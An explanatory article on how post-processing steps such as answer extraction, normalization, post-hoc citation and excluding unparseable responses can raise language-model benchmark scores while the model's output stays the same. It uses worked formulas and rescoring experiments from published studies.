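# Post-processing that raises AI benchmark scores without changing the model

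## How a model's text becomes a score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The published result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. That number depends on a chain of software as well as the model, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model alone. One program builds the prompt, the model writes text, and other programs clean the text, extract an answer, sometimes attach sources, and compare the result with a reference. Post-processing is every step after the model stops writing, so changing it can raise the score without changing the model or the text it wrote.

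Most post-processing has an ordinary purpose, such as finding the number in a paragraph so that a program can score it, or giving a research assistant's user a link to the source. But when a developer reports that a system now cites better or solves more problems, the gain may come from the model, the software around it, or both, and readers can't tell which from the headline number. To separate these, we call the score of the model's unaltered text the *model score* and the score of the whole pipeline's output the *system score*. A *post-processing patch*, or *patch*, is a rule or program that acts on the finished text before anyone scores it or sees it.

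### One question, step by step

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book of measurements on openly available models, describes scoring as a chain: prompt, generated text, extractor, normalized answer, score. An invented example illustrates these steps.

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "How long is the Harrow Bridge, in meters?" with the reference answer 1250. The system under test uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, so the model can use them as well as what it learned in training. In this example, the search returns two passages.

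- Passage 1: "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932 and carries two lanes."
- Passage 2: "Engineers closed the Harrow Bridge, which is 1,250 meters long, for repairs in 1987."

The prompt contains both passages, the question and an instruction to answer it. The model generates this text: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932. The bridge is 1,250 meters long." It does nothing after that.

A patch now adds "(passage 2)" after the second sentence. The *answer extractor*, the rule or program that picks the final answer out of the response, runs next. A simple extractor takes the last number in the text. It returns the correct answer, 1,250, from the model's original text, but returns the passage number, 2, from the patched text. The order of the steps therefore matters even in a toy pipeline, and a patch that raises one score can ruin another.

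If the extractor does return "1,250", a literal comparison with "1250" still fails because of the comma. Normalization removes such differences. Verma gives the example of an answer that may appear as 18, $18 or 18.0, and asks evaluators to state how they treat commas, signs, decimals, units and percentages. After normalization, "1,250" matches "1250" and the question earns 1 point. The benchmark score is the average of the points over all questions.

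Standard evaluation tools include these steps. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness library has filters, which its *Filters* documentation page defines as "post-processing steps applied to raw model outputs before scoring." Some benchmarks replace parts of the chain. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs and collates benchmarks, notes that coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified run the model's code against a test suite, while SimpleQA uses a second language model to extract and grade the answer.

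### Three families of patch

Most patches belong to one of three families. The table applies each to the bridge example.

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc citation | The bridge is 1,250 meters long. | The bridge is 1,250 meters long (passage 2). |
| Output reformatting | The bridge is 1,250 meters long. | Final answer: 1,250 meters |
| Answer extraction | The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932. The bridge is 1,250 meters long. | 1,250 |

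*Post-hoc citation*, or citation back-filling, attaches sources to an answer after the model has written it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a typical version as a baseline. After the model answers the question, a program splits the answer and the retrieved documents into sentences, then searches the documents for evidence in two ways, by matching keywords and by comparing numerical representations of meaning. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark for answers with citations, includes a simpler version. For each statement, a program cites the best match among 100 retrieved passages. Alternatively, the model can write the citations itself as it answers. ALCE's basic set-up does this by numbering the passages in the prompt and telling the model to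 cite them.

The boundary of this family varies a little between papers. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) includes any method that adds or checks citations after drafting. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes something narrower, in which a program traces sources by examining signals inside the model, such as attention patterns. Other methods find documents after drafting and revise the answer to agree with them, which may change the claims themselves rather than only attach sources.

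Output reformatting changes the form of a response and is meant to preserve its content. It can be as simple as removing spaces or converting text to lowercase. Before scoring, Gao and colleagues cut each response at the first line break because models without instruction training may continue into irrelevant text. Reformatting matters most when *format compliance* is low, meaning that a model seldom writes its answer in the form the extractor expects.

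Answer extraction is the only family of post-processing that a benchmark with free-text answers almost always needs. Verma compares three rules for arithmetic problems: take the last number, take the number after a literal "####" marker, or look for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is". The marker rule missed correct answers elsewhere in the response, and the phrase rule sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. Since some extractor is always present, the "unpatched" model score must be defined by convention, and the natural choice is the score from the benchmark's own published extractor with nothing added.

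### The byte-identical test

The strict test for "no change in model behavior" is that the generated text, before any patch, is byte-for-byte identical in the two conditions. In practice, an evaluator generates the responses once, saves them as *frozen outputs*, and scores them under each condition. Verma froze one model's answers to 1,319 grade-school math problems and changed only the extractor, which moved accuracy by up to 35.78 percentage points.

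Running the model again is a poor substitute for saving its original outputs. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, and even a temperature of zero does not reliably give the same text every time, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance comes from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Output still varies for reasons such as how a provider batches requests together. NAAIMES also separates the generation of outputs (prompts and model settings) from their evaluation (scoring rules and graders), and tells evaluators to keep full logs, which others need in order to apply the test.

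"The weights did not change" is a much weaker claim, because the same weights can produce different text for the scorer. In another of Verma's experiments, the weights, prompts and scoring rule were fixed, and only the maximum length of a response varied. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The eight-token limit had cut off every response.

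A *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model, changes the text less obviously, by controlling what the model sees and what actions it can take. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses moves some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 11% to 15%. Such a gain may be real and useful, but it comes from the model writing different text.

Repeated sampling is harder to classify. One of Gao and colleagues' methods has the model write four answers to each question and keeps the one with the best automatic citation score. An example configuration in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation generates 64 solutions to each problem and takes a majority vote, and the library lists voting among its filters, along with whitespace removal. Neither method changes any individual response, but the score describes a system that wrote 4 or 64 responses, so comparing it with the score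 of a single response fails the test. A comparison of two extractors on the same 64 saved responses does pass.

Training can also teach a model little more than an answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding outputs that a program can check, and math checkers often look for the final answer inside a typeset box. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B received a reward just for producing a boxed expression. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong, improved results on MATH-500 by about 29%, but rewarding correct answers improved them more.

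*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared strict and lenient scoring of a model after short training on grade-school problems. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 0.13 when only answers in the trained format counted, and by 0.03 under a lenient rule. This is not post-processing, because training changed the weights as well as the text. But reformatting the answers might have produced most of the strict gain without changing the model, so training results also call for caution.

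### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

Checking citations by hand is slow, so benchmarks use an *entailment model*, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another. Gao and colleagues used one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise supports the hypothesis and 0 if not. In ALCE, the premise is the text of the cited passages and the hypothesis is one statement, usually a sentence, from the answer.

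Write $\phi(p, h)$ for the classifier's output on premise $p$ and hypothesis $h$. Take a statement $s$ that cites a set of passages $C$.

- **Citation recall** of $s$ is 1 if $C$ is not empty and $\phi(C, s) = 1$, with all the passages in $C$ joined into one premise. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.
- **Citation precision** applies to each citation $c$ in $C$. A citation is irrelevant if $\phi(c, s) = 0$ and $\phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$: it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations support it without help. The precision of $c$ is 1 if $s$ has recall 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

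The bridge answer has two statements. Without citations, its recall is 0, even though both statements are true and the passages contain both facts. If a patch attaches passage 1 to the first statement and passage 2 to the second, recall and precision both become 1, assuming the classifier makes no errors. If a cruder patch attaches both passages to both statements, recall is still 1 because the joined passages support each statement, but precision is only 0.5 because two of the four citations are irrelevant.

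Gao and colleagues checked the classifier, TRUE, against human annotators and measured an accuracy of 85.1% for recall and 77.6% for precision. TRUE outputs only yes or no, so it cannot register partial support and sometimes marks a partly useful citation as irrelevant. The agreement with humans also weakened when the system had used the metric to choose its answers. On a sample of questions from ASQA, one of ALCE's datasets, picking the best of four answers by automatic recall raised that recall from 75.3 to 83.9, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3.

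Neither measure assesses the quality of the answer. As a check, Gao and colleagues submitted the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer, citing that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7, but the share of correct short answers was 18.9, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores. The two measures also do not assess *citation faithfulness*, which is whether the model relied on the cited source to produce the statement. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) adapts the ALCE measures and states this limit explicitly for its own scores.

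Other papers use the same names for different quantities. Saxena and colleagues define citation precision as the fraction of a system's citations that match a reference list, and citation recall as the fraction of the reference list that the system found. A passage that fully supports a statement but is missing from the list counts as an error under their definition and as a success in ALCE. Their human raters judge "answer correctness" by whether the cited evidence supports every claim, which is close to what ALCE calls citation recall and mostly unrelated to what it calls correctness. Gao and colleagues point to a third definition of precision, from a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which human judges could give credit for partial support when no single citation supported the whole statement. Precision figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define precision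 the same way.

### Restored and unearned credit

A patch that raises a score on frozen outputs may restore credit that a strict scorer wrongly withheld. If the benchmark accepts only a line beginning "Final answer:", the bridge response scores 0 though it is right, and a reformatting patch corrects the mistake. Such errors are common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic answer checkers, reports an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) reports that the largest source of such errors in a big collection of math problems was language differences, for example where the reference answer or the response contains ordinary words.

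A patch can also give an answer credit it hasn't earned. Suppose the model had written, "I could not find the length, but the bridge has 1,250 bolts." The last-number rule would return 1,250, and the scorer would mark it correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a real checker with a comparable fault, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Scoring code can do the same for citations. Mody found that an earlier version of the study's program credited a citation that supported a statement on its own, even when the cited passages together failed the entailment test. ALCE's definition does not allow that credit. When Mody rescored the saved answers, precision for the uncompressed baseline on ASQA fell from 0.5622 to 0.5086. Some of the citations that lost credit may still have been good, because the classifier read at most 512 tokens at a time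 and joining several passages could push the relevant sentence past that limit.

A restored point and an unearned point raise the total score equally, so someone has to read the responses whose marks changed to tell the two apart. Verma recommends validating an extractor against a hand-labeled sample that includes awkward cases, such as intermediate numbers, several boxed expressions and malformed formatting.

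Post-hoc citation complicates the distinction, because whether a point is earned can depend on what the score is taken to measure. Suppose the model knew the length of the bridge from training and ignored both passages, and a patch then attached passage 2, which does support the sentence. The credit is fair if the score measures the system's output, since a reader can follow the citation and confirm the length. But it doesn't show that the model grounds its answers in sources.

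## How the scoring formulas let a fixed text earn more

Accuracy and citation recall are averages of a program's yes-or-no decisions. The program can reject good output or accept bad output. Given the rate of each error, we can calculate how much a patch can change a score while the model's text stays fixed, and how much of that change is credit for good output the program had wrongly rejected.

### Accuracy and the extractor's two errors

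Take one model's frozen outputs on a benchmark. Let $p$ be the share of responses whose intended answer is right, meaning the answer a careful reader would take from the text. Let $r$ be the share of those right responses that the extractor recovers, and $e$ the share of wrong responses that it credits anyway. Measured accuracy is

$$A = p\,r + (1-p)\,e.$$

Suppose two models are both right on 80% of questions, and the extractor never credits a wrong answer, so $e = 0$. The first model nearly always writes its answer in the expected form, so it has $r = 0.95$ and scores 76%. The second often uses a different form, so it has $r = 0.70$ and scores 56%. A better extractor that recovers 98% of right answers from both models closes this 20-point gap, and each scores 78.4%. The second model gains 22.4 points from the same text, all of them for right answers that the first extractor missed.

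More generally, a patch that changes the two rates by $\Delta r$ and $\Delta e$ changes accuracy by $p\,\Delta r + (1-p)\,\Delta e$. The first term is restored credit and the second is unearned credit. Suppose a more permissive extractor raises $r$ from 0.90 to 0.95 and $e$ from 0 to 0.10. A model with $p = 0.90$ gains 5.5 points, of which 1 is unearned, while a model with $p = 0.30$ gains 8.5 points, of which 7 are unearned. Permissive extractors inflate the scores of weak models most because weak models give more wrong answers that can be credited.

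A response can earn this kind of credit without containing an answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extractor then treated letters in the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. After the auditors raised the limit to 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

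Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for a language model that grades answers. In the vocabulary of medical testing, which they use, $r$ is the grader's sensitivity and $1-e$ its specificity. They show that measured accuracy is too high when $p$ is below $e/(e + 1 - r)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. With $e = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, the crossover is at 75%. If both rates are known, a formula from 1978 recovers the true accuracy:

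$$p = \frac{A - e}{r - e}.$$

For the model that scored 56%, this gives 0.56/0.70, or 80%.

The correction works only with the rates for the model in question. Imperfect scoring can reverse the gap between two models if their rates differ, but only shrinks it if they share the same $r$ and $e$ and $r$ exceeds $e$. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark. On biology, one grader's $r - e$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which means it barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A correction that assumed the same rates for both models produced a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) follows the safer practice of hand-checking a sample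 of parsed answers and correcting the scores separately for each model, task and set-up.

Extraction errors also affect calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its scored accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and 80% accurate looks badly overconfident if extraction errors lower its scored accuracy to 56%.

### Citation recall when a patch can search for support

A back-filling patch gets several attempts at each statement. Suppose it runs the entailment model on $k$ retrieved passages and attaches one that the model accepts. Let $f$ be the rate at which the entailment model accepts a passage that does not support the statement. If none of the $k$ passages supports the statement and the errors are independent, the model rejects all of them with probability $(1-f)^k$. The statement therefore finds apparent support with probability

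$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

In a hypothetical set of answers with 100 statements, the retrieved passages support 60, and the model has already cited 50 of those correctly, so citation recall starts at 50%. If the entailment model always recognizes real support, a full back-fill adds the 10 missing citations. With $f = 0.05$ and $k = 5$, each of the 40 unsupported statements also has a 23% chance of getting a citation, and about 9 of them do. Recall rises to about 69%, and about 9 of the 19 added points are unearned.

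The unearned part grows quickly with the size of the search.

| Passages searched | Chance of false support per statement | Recall after back-fill (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 62% |
| 5 | 23% | 69% |
| 10 | 40% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 86% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% |

ALCE's citation precision would not detect these false citations, because the patch gives each statement a single passage that the entailment model has already accepted. In the five-passage example, automatic precision is 100%, while true precision is 60 out of 69, or 87%.

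Independence is probably the least realistic assumption here. An entailment model can respond to features of the statement, or to words the statement shares with a passage, and either could make it accept several wrong passages for the same statement. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) cite earlier work in which classifiers that saw only the claim did well on a fact-checking benchmark. They also suggest that models mistake topical overlap for support.

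With correlated errors of this kind, the formula gives an upper bound for a given $f$. If each statement passes against either every passage or none, searching five passages adds no more false citations than searching one, so the patch adds 2 rather than 9. For an intermediate case, suppose that one statement in ten has $f = 0.5$ and the rest have $f = 0$. The average $f$ is still 0.05, and the search adds about 4 false citations.

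A search returns the passages most similar to a statement, and these are harder to judge than random passages. ALCE's simplest back-filling method doesn't use the entailment model, so it tries only one passage per statement. But that passage is the most similar one, which the scorer is perhaps most likely to mistake for support.

### One model for choosing and scoring

In the 100-statement example, the same entailment model chose the citations and scored them, so every false citation the patch accepted was accepted again and earned a point. If a different entailment model, also with $f = 0.05$, did the scoring and its errors were independent of the patch's, it would accept only about 5% of the 9 false citations, and recall would be 60.5% rather than 69%. Real entailment models tend to share training data and weaknesses, so a second one would probably remove less of the inflation.

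The clearest measurement of the effect comes from research on search engines. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, used data from a 2024 shared evaluation of search systems in which a language-model tool called UMBRELA graded the relevance of passages. They simulated every system re-ranking its results by UMBRELA's grades and then being scored with those same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when human judges labeled relevance.

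The re-ranking did improve the results, since scores based on human judgments consistently rose. The circular scoring exaggerated the improvement and distorted the ranking of the systems. UMBRELA ordered about 8% of system pairs differently from the human judges before re-ranking, and 18% afterward. Humans judged only 27 queries, so small differences between systems mean little, but a gap of more than 0.2 is hard to attribute to noise.

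*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) draws from this result the rule that evaluators should not score a system with a procedure that the system, or a close relative of it, may contain. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many papers warn about this circularity but few have measured it. The best-of-four experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some indication of the size of the effect for citations. A little over half of the gain in automatic recall remained when humans judged the citations.

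Circularity doesn't always produce a net overestimate. In Mody's study of compressed context, one entailment model picks source passages from up to 10 candidates and then scores the citations to them. Mody warns that errors in the two steps may be correlated, but says the direction of the overall bias is unknown because the procedure also misses real support. Its keyword search can miss paraphrases, and testing passages one at a time rejects claims that are supported only by two passages together. The gap Mody found between citations to compressed text and citations to original sources, discussed later, depends on this procedure.

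Human labels provide a check on the entailment model that doesn't rely on its own scores. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding the right source for a statement on 1,375 questions about research papers, where annotators had marked the supporting passages. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, ranked a marked passage first 69% of the time, while the entailment model's score did so 58% of the time. Scoring with the entailment model would have hidden this weakness, because the passage it ranks first is by definition the one it scores highest.

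Switching to another automatic scorer is a weaker remedy. Goo and colleagues also scored the same outputs with five entailment models and other automatic judges. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and much of the increase came from strict judges rejecting good citations. Scores from before and after a patch therefore need to come from the same scorer, preferably one that wasn't used to choose the citations.

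### Dropping answers from the denominator

A patch can raise accuracy by excluding unparseable responses from the denominator. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 50 are right, 20 are wrong and 30 contain no answer that the extractor can parse. Accuracy is 50% over all responses and 71% over the parseable ones. In general, if a share $u$ of responses is unparseable, dropping them multiplies accuracy by $1/(1-u)$.

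Whether 71% overstates $p$ depends on the 30 unparseable responses. If they contain the right answer as often as the parsed ones do, 71% is the better estimate. If they are mostly rambling or abandoned attempts at hard questions, the true value may be close to 50%. It could also be as high as 80%, if every unparseable response contained the right answer.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in a task where models identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Gemma-4 gave 2 parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Because the benchmark excluded invalid answers, the model scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither number is a good measure of the model, which scored 70.9% when the auditors reran the task with a standardized pipeline. On another benchmark's vulnerability-scoring task, they rescored the saved outputs, giving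 unparseable answers the worst possible score instead of dropping them. Nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9.

When nearly every response parses, it hardly matters whether parse failures are excluded or counted as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unextractable responses, but these were only 71 of 102,048. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, counting parse failures as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. The effect can differ between models, however. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), gpt-oss-20b failed to produce a valid category for 9 of 38,377 items in a document-classification task, while Mistral 7B failed on 2,771. Removing the failures raised Mistral 7B's score by about three points but did not change how three prompts ranked on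 that model.

A fixed denominator prevents a model from gaining by not answering. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, uses one for this reason and counts refusals, unparseable answers and missing outputs as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) instead excludes parsing failures, and supports this by attributing them to the models rather than the parser, for example when a response gives several contradictory answers. That seems a better argument for counting them as wrong. Only 1.3% of the responses in its validation sample were affected, so the choice probably changed the overall results by about a percentage point at most.

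Another option is to bound the result by counting the missing answers first in one direction and then in the other. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in model judgments, does this with its unparseable responses. Its bounds are wide for some models, because the share of unparseable responses ranged from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared three treatments of unparsed ratings for seven models that graded answers. Counting those ratings as positive, as negative or not at all changed a model's error rate by at most 0.061.

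Deleting citations can also raise a citation score that ignores uncited statements. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) provides two modes. One penalizes statements that need a citation and lack one, and the other ignores every statement without a citation. The second mode is reasonable because users of many commercial search tools see only the cited sources, but a patch can easily exploit it. If a model cites sources for 80 of 100 statements and the entailment model accepts the citations for 50 of them, recall over cited statements is 62.5%. Deleting the 30 rejected citations raises that figure to 100%, while recall over all statements stays at 50%.

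Excluding some text from scoring is still sensible, since an opening line such as "There are several possible reasons" needs no source. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, exempt an uncited sentence from scoring only if the cited sentences in the same answer entail it. They explain that otherwise two uncited sentences that entailed each other would both be exempt. *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (2024) excludes whole answers that contain no citation. This is fair to a model that correctly reports that no source is relevant, but it also exempts a model that should have cited one.

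### Choosing the best of many patches

A developer who tries many patches on the test questions and keeps the best can raise the score even if none of them helps. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and each patch changes the marks on 40 of them, up or down with equal probability. The net change averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 questions. The best of 20 independent patches will average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, a gain of about 12 questions, or 2.4 percentage points. Its expected gain on new questions is zero. Real patches overlap, so 20 of them are equivalent to fewer independent attempts, and the gain would be smaller.

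Selection can also happen without anyone comparing totals. A developer reads the responses that scored zero, finds right answers that the extractor missed, and writes rules to catch them. These rules raise $r$ on the test questions. The developer has less reason to read the responses that scored a point, so any increase in $e$ is likely to go unnoticed.

Choosing the patch on separate questions and then scoring the test set once removes the gain from luck. It doesn't reduce a high $e$, because a rule that credits wrong answers will also credit them on new questions.

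RedSage-Bench, another benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, reports three metrics on the same responses, with no official score among them. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its text had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Someone who picked the metric after seeing the results could report either number.

### Rates that only measurement can supply

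The formulas hold for any values of $r$, $e$ and $f$, so they don't show how large these effects are in practice. For extractors, the rates depend on the parser and on how the model writes its answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which its parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with 0.9% false positives. A patch to that parser could recover few additional answers, but the spread between extractors on grade-school math, mentioned earlier, shows that patches to others could recover many.

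Estimates of $f$ vary even more, mainly with how closely the wrong passage resembles a right one. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real legal citations and asked fourteen model configurations to spot the errors. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models caught 93–100% of the errors, so $f$ was at most 7%. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions, so $f$ was 39–63%. Goo and colleagues found a similar contrast using one entailment model at one threshold. The model missed 10% of unsupported pairs built from other passages in the same paper, and 63% of harder pairs that humans had labeled unsupported.

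Training also affects the rate of false support. Qiu and colleagues tested versions of one model that differed only in the kind of insufficient evidence they had seen in training. On 54 human-checked examples of related but insufficient evidence, the versions' rates of false support ranged from 7% to 91%.

The example's value of 0.05 is therefore plausible for clearly off-topic passages but too low for many that a search would return. With $f = 0.4$ and five passages, about 37 of the 40 unsupportable statements would gain a citation if the errors were independent, and 16 if they were perfectly correlated.

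The entailment model that Deng and colleagues chose predicted human citations with 82.3% accuracy, but many combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates could produce that figure. Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. When Goo and colleagues tested models on scientific claims, one recognized 90% of supported claims and wrongly accepted 46% of unsupported ones, while another recognized 25% and wrongly accepted 3%.

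Some citation judges err mostly on the strict side. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into a long cited report and had eight language models check its claims against the sources. The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest kinds of edit and nearly all of those with the most obvious. But they also rejected 18–47% of the claims that the sources supported. These results come from one deliberately difficult document, and spotting an inserted error may be easier than noticing that a related passage falls slightly short of supporting a claim. At the 47% rate, only about 32 of the 60 supportable statements in the earlier example would earn credit, so measured recall after a back-fill could be below its true value.

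## Experiments that rescore the same answers with different extractors

When evaluators rescore frozen outputs with a different extractor, the score can stay the same or move by almost 80 percentage points.

### Three rules on one set of answers

Verma ran the cleanest of these tests, on 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, answered each problem once, in at most 512 tokens.

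| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a "####" marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase or equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule accepts a number only directly after "####", where GSM8K's reference solutions put the answer. It missed right answers in responses that continued past the marker or gave their final value elsewhere. The last-number rule recovered enough of these to mark 33 more answers correct in total than the marker rule did.

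The phrase rule got 472 fewer questions right than the last-number rule. It looks for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and takes the last number only if it finds none of them. If a response has one line ending in "4 × 6 = 24" and then explains that adding 10 more eggs gives 34, the phrase rule can return 24, an intermediate result. The two rules return the same number when no pattern matches, so the whole gap comes from responses where a pattern did match.

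As Verma points out, the experiment doesn't show which rule is right. Verma inspected some of the responses but gives no hand-labeled count of errors, so the 127 responses that the last-number rule rejected may include right answers that it extracted incorrectly, and some of the 1,192 it accepted may have matched by chance. The rule's name also isn't enough to identify it. Another experiment in the same book, with the same model, questions and token limit, gives a "strict" accuracy of 92.04%, about 4 points above the strict marker rule's score here.

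### Finding an answer and comparing it with the reference

After an extractor finds the answer, the scorer decides whether it equals the reference. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) measures both steps on saved answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model answered the 500 problems of MATH-500 eight times. Both also answered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is harder and has only whole-number answers.

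The prompt told the models to end with a line beginning "Answer:". But Qwen3 was trained to put its final answer in a typeset box, and it often wrote only the box. The simplest of the three scorers looked for the "Answer:" line and, after some cleanup, compared its text with the correct answer. The second did the same but also accepted boxed answers. The third used Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library that parses answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal.

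| Scorer | 8B, MATH-500 | 14B, MATH-500 | 8B, AIME 2024 | 14B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only | 18.55% | 35.05% | 5.00% | 2.08% |
| "Answer:" line or box | 78.15% | 71.73% | 73.33% | 76.67% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 94.53% | 75.83% | 80.00% |

On MATH-500, accepting boxed answers added 59.6 points to the 8B model's score, and Math-Verify added another 18.2. Math-Verify accepts 0.5 when the reference is ½, and 2√2 when it is √8, while a text comparison rejects both. It added only 2 to 3 points on AIME 2024, probably because the answers are whole numbers, which can be written in few ways. The post attributes the 18.2 points to the comparison step, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so part of the gain may come from extraction.

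Which model scored higher on MATH-500 also depended on the scorer. The 14B model led by 16.5 points when only the "Answer:" line counted, but the 8B model led by 6.4 points once boxed answers counted and by 1.8 points under Math-Verify.

The 18.55% is a fair measure of how often the 8B model gave a right answer in the form the prompt requested, but a very poor measure of its mathematical ability. Math-Verify measures that ability much better, though symbolic equality can be too generous. One of the post's examples of a recovered answer is x² − 2x + 1, where the reference is (x − 1)². The two are equal, but the expanded form would not answer a problem that asked for the factored form.

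### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In February 2025, a change of math scorer had large effects on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on several benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of 1,324 of the hardest problems from a collection of school and university mathematics. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the scorer for these problems and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

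The old scorer expected a response to end with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It converted the bracketed part into a symbolic expression and compared that with the reference. Each step could fail:

- **Extraction:** it missed right answers that the model had put in a box or introduced with other words.
- **Conversion:** it could not read intervals, matrices or percentages, and it turned the equation of a plane into 0.
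- **Comparison:** it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, along with "k = 1" and "1".

With Math-Verify, models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, perhaps because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. The gains varied widely across model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the math ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below. In the overall ranking, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose 200 places or more.

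Hugging Face first noticed the problem when Qwen models scored far below their developer's published results. That gap and the examples of rejected answers make it very likely that most of the gain came from restoring credit for correct answers. But the post doesn't report how often wrong answers received credit, or specify whether the company scored saved responses or generated new ones. The 4.66-point gain is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of changing only the extractor than the Qwen3 comparison, though it covers far more models.

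The corrected ranking did not have a long life. According to a comment below the post, the leaderboard is "not an active project anymore".

### Light parsing in a linguistics contest

Frontier models also lose points because of formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada et al., 2026) tested 15 models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where secondary school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. Most problems require a list of answers, which the scorer compares with the reference list by position, so a model that omits or adds a line can lose credit for every answer after it. The score combines exact matches with partial matches of letter sequences.

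The organizers scored each model's output before and after a light parsing step, which removed item labels and typographic marks and split up lists written on one line. These are six of the results:

| Model | Before parsing | After parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
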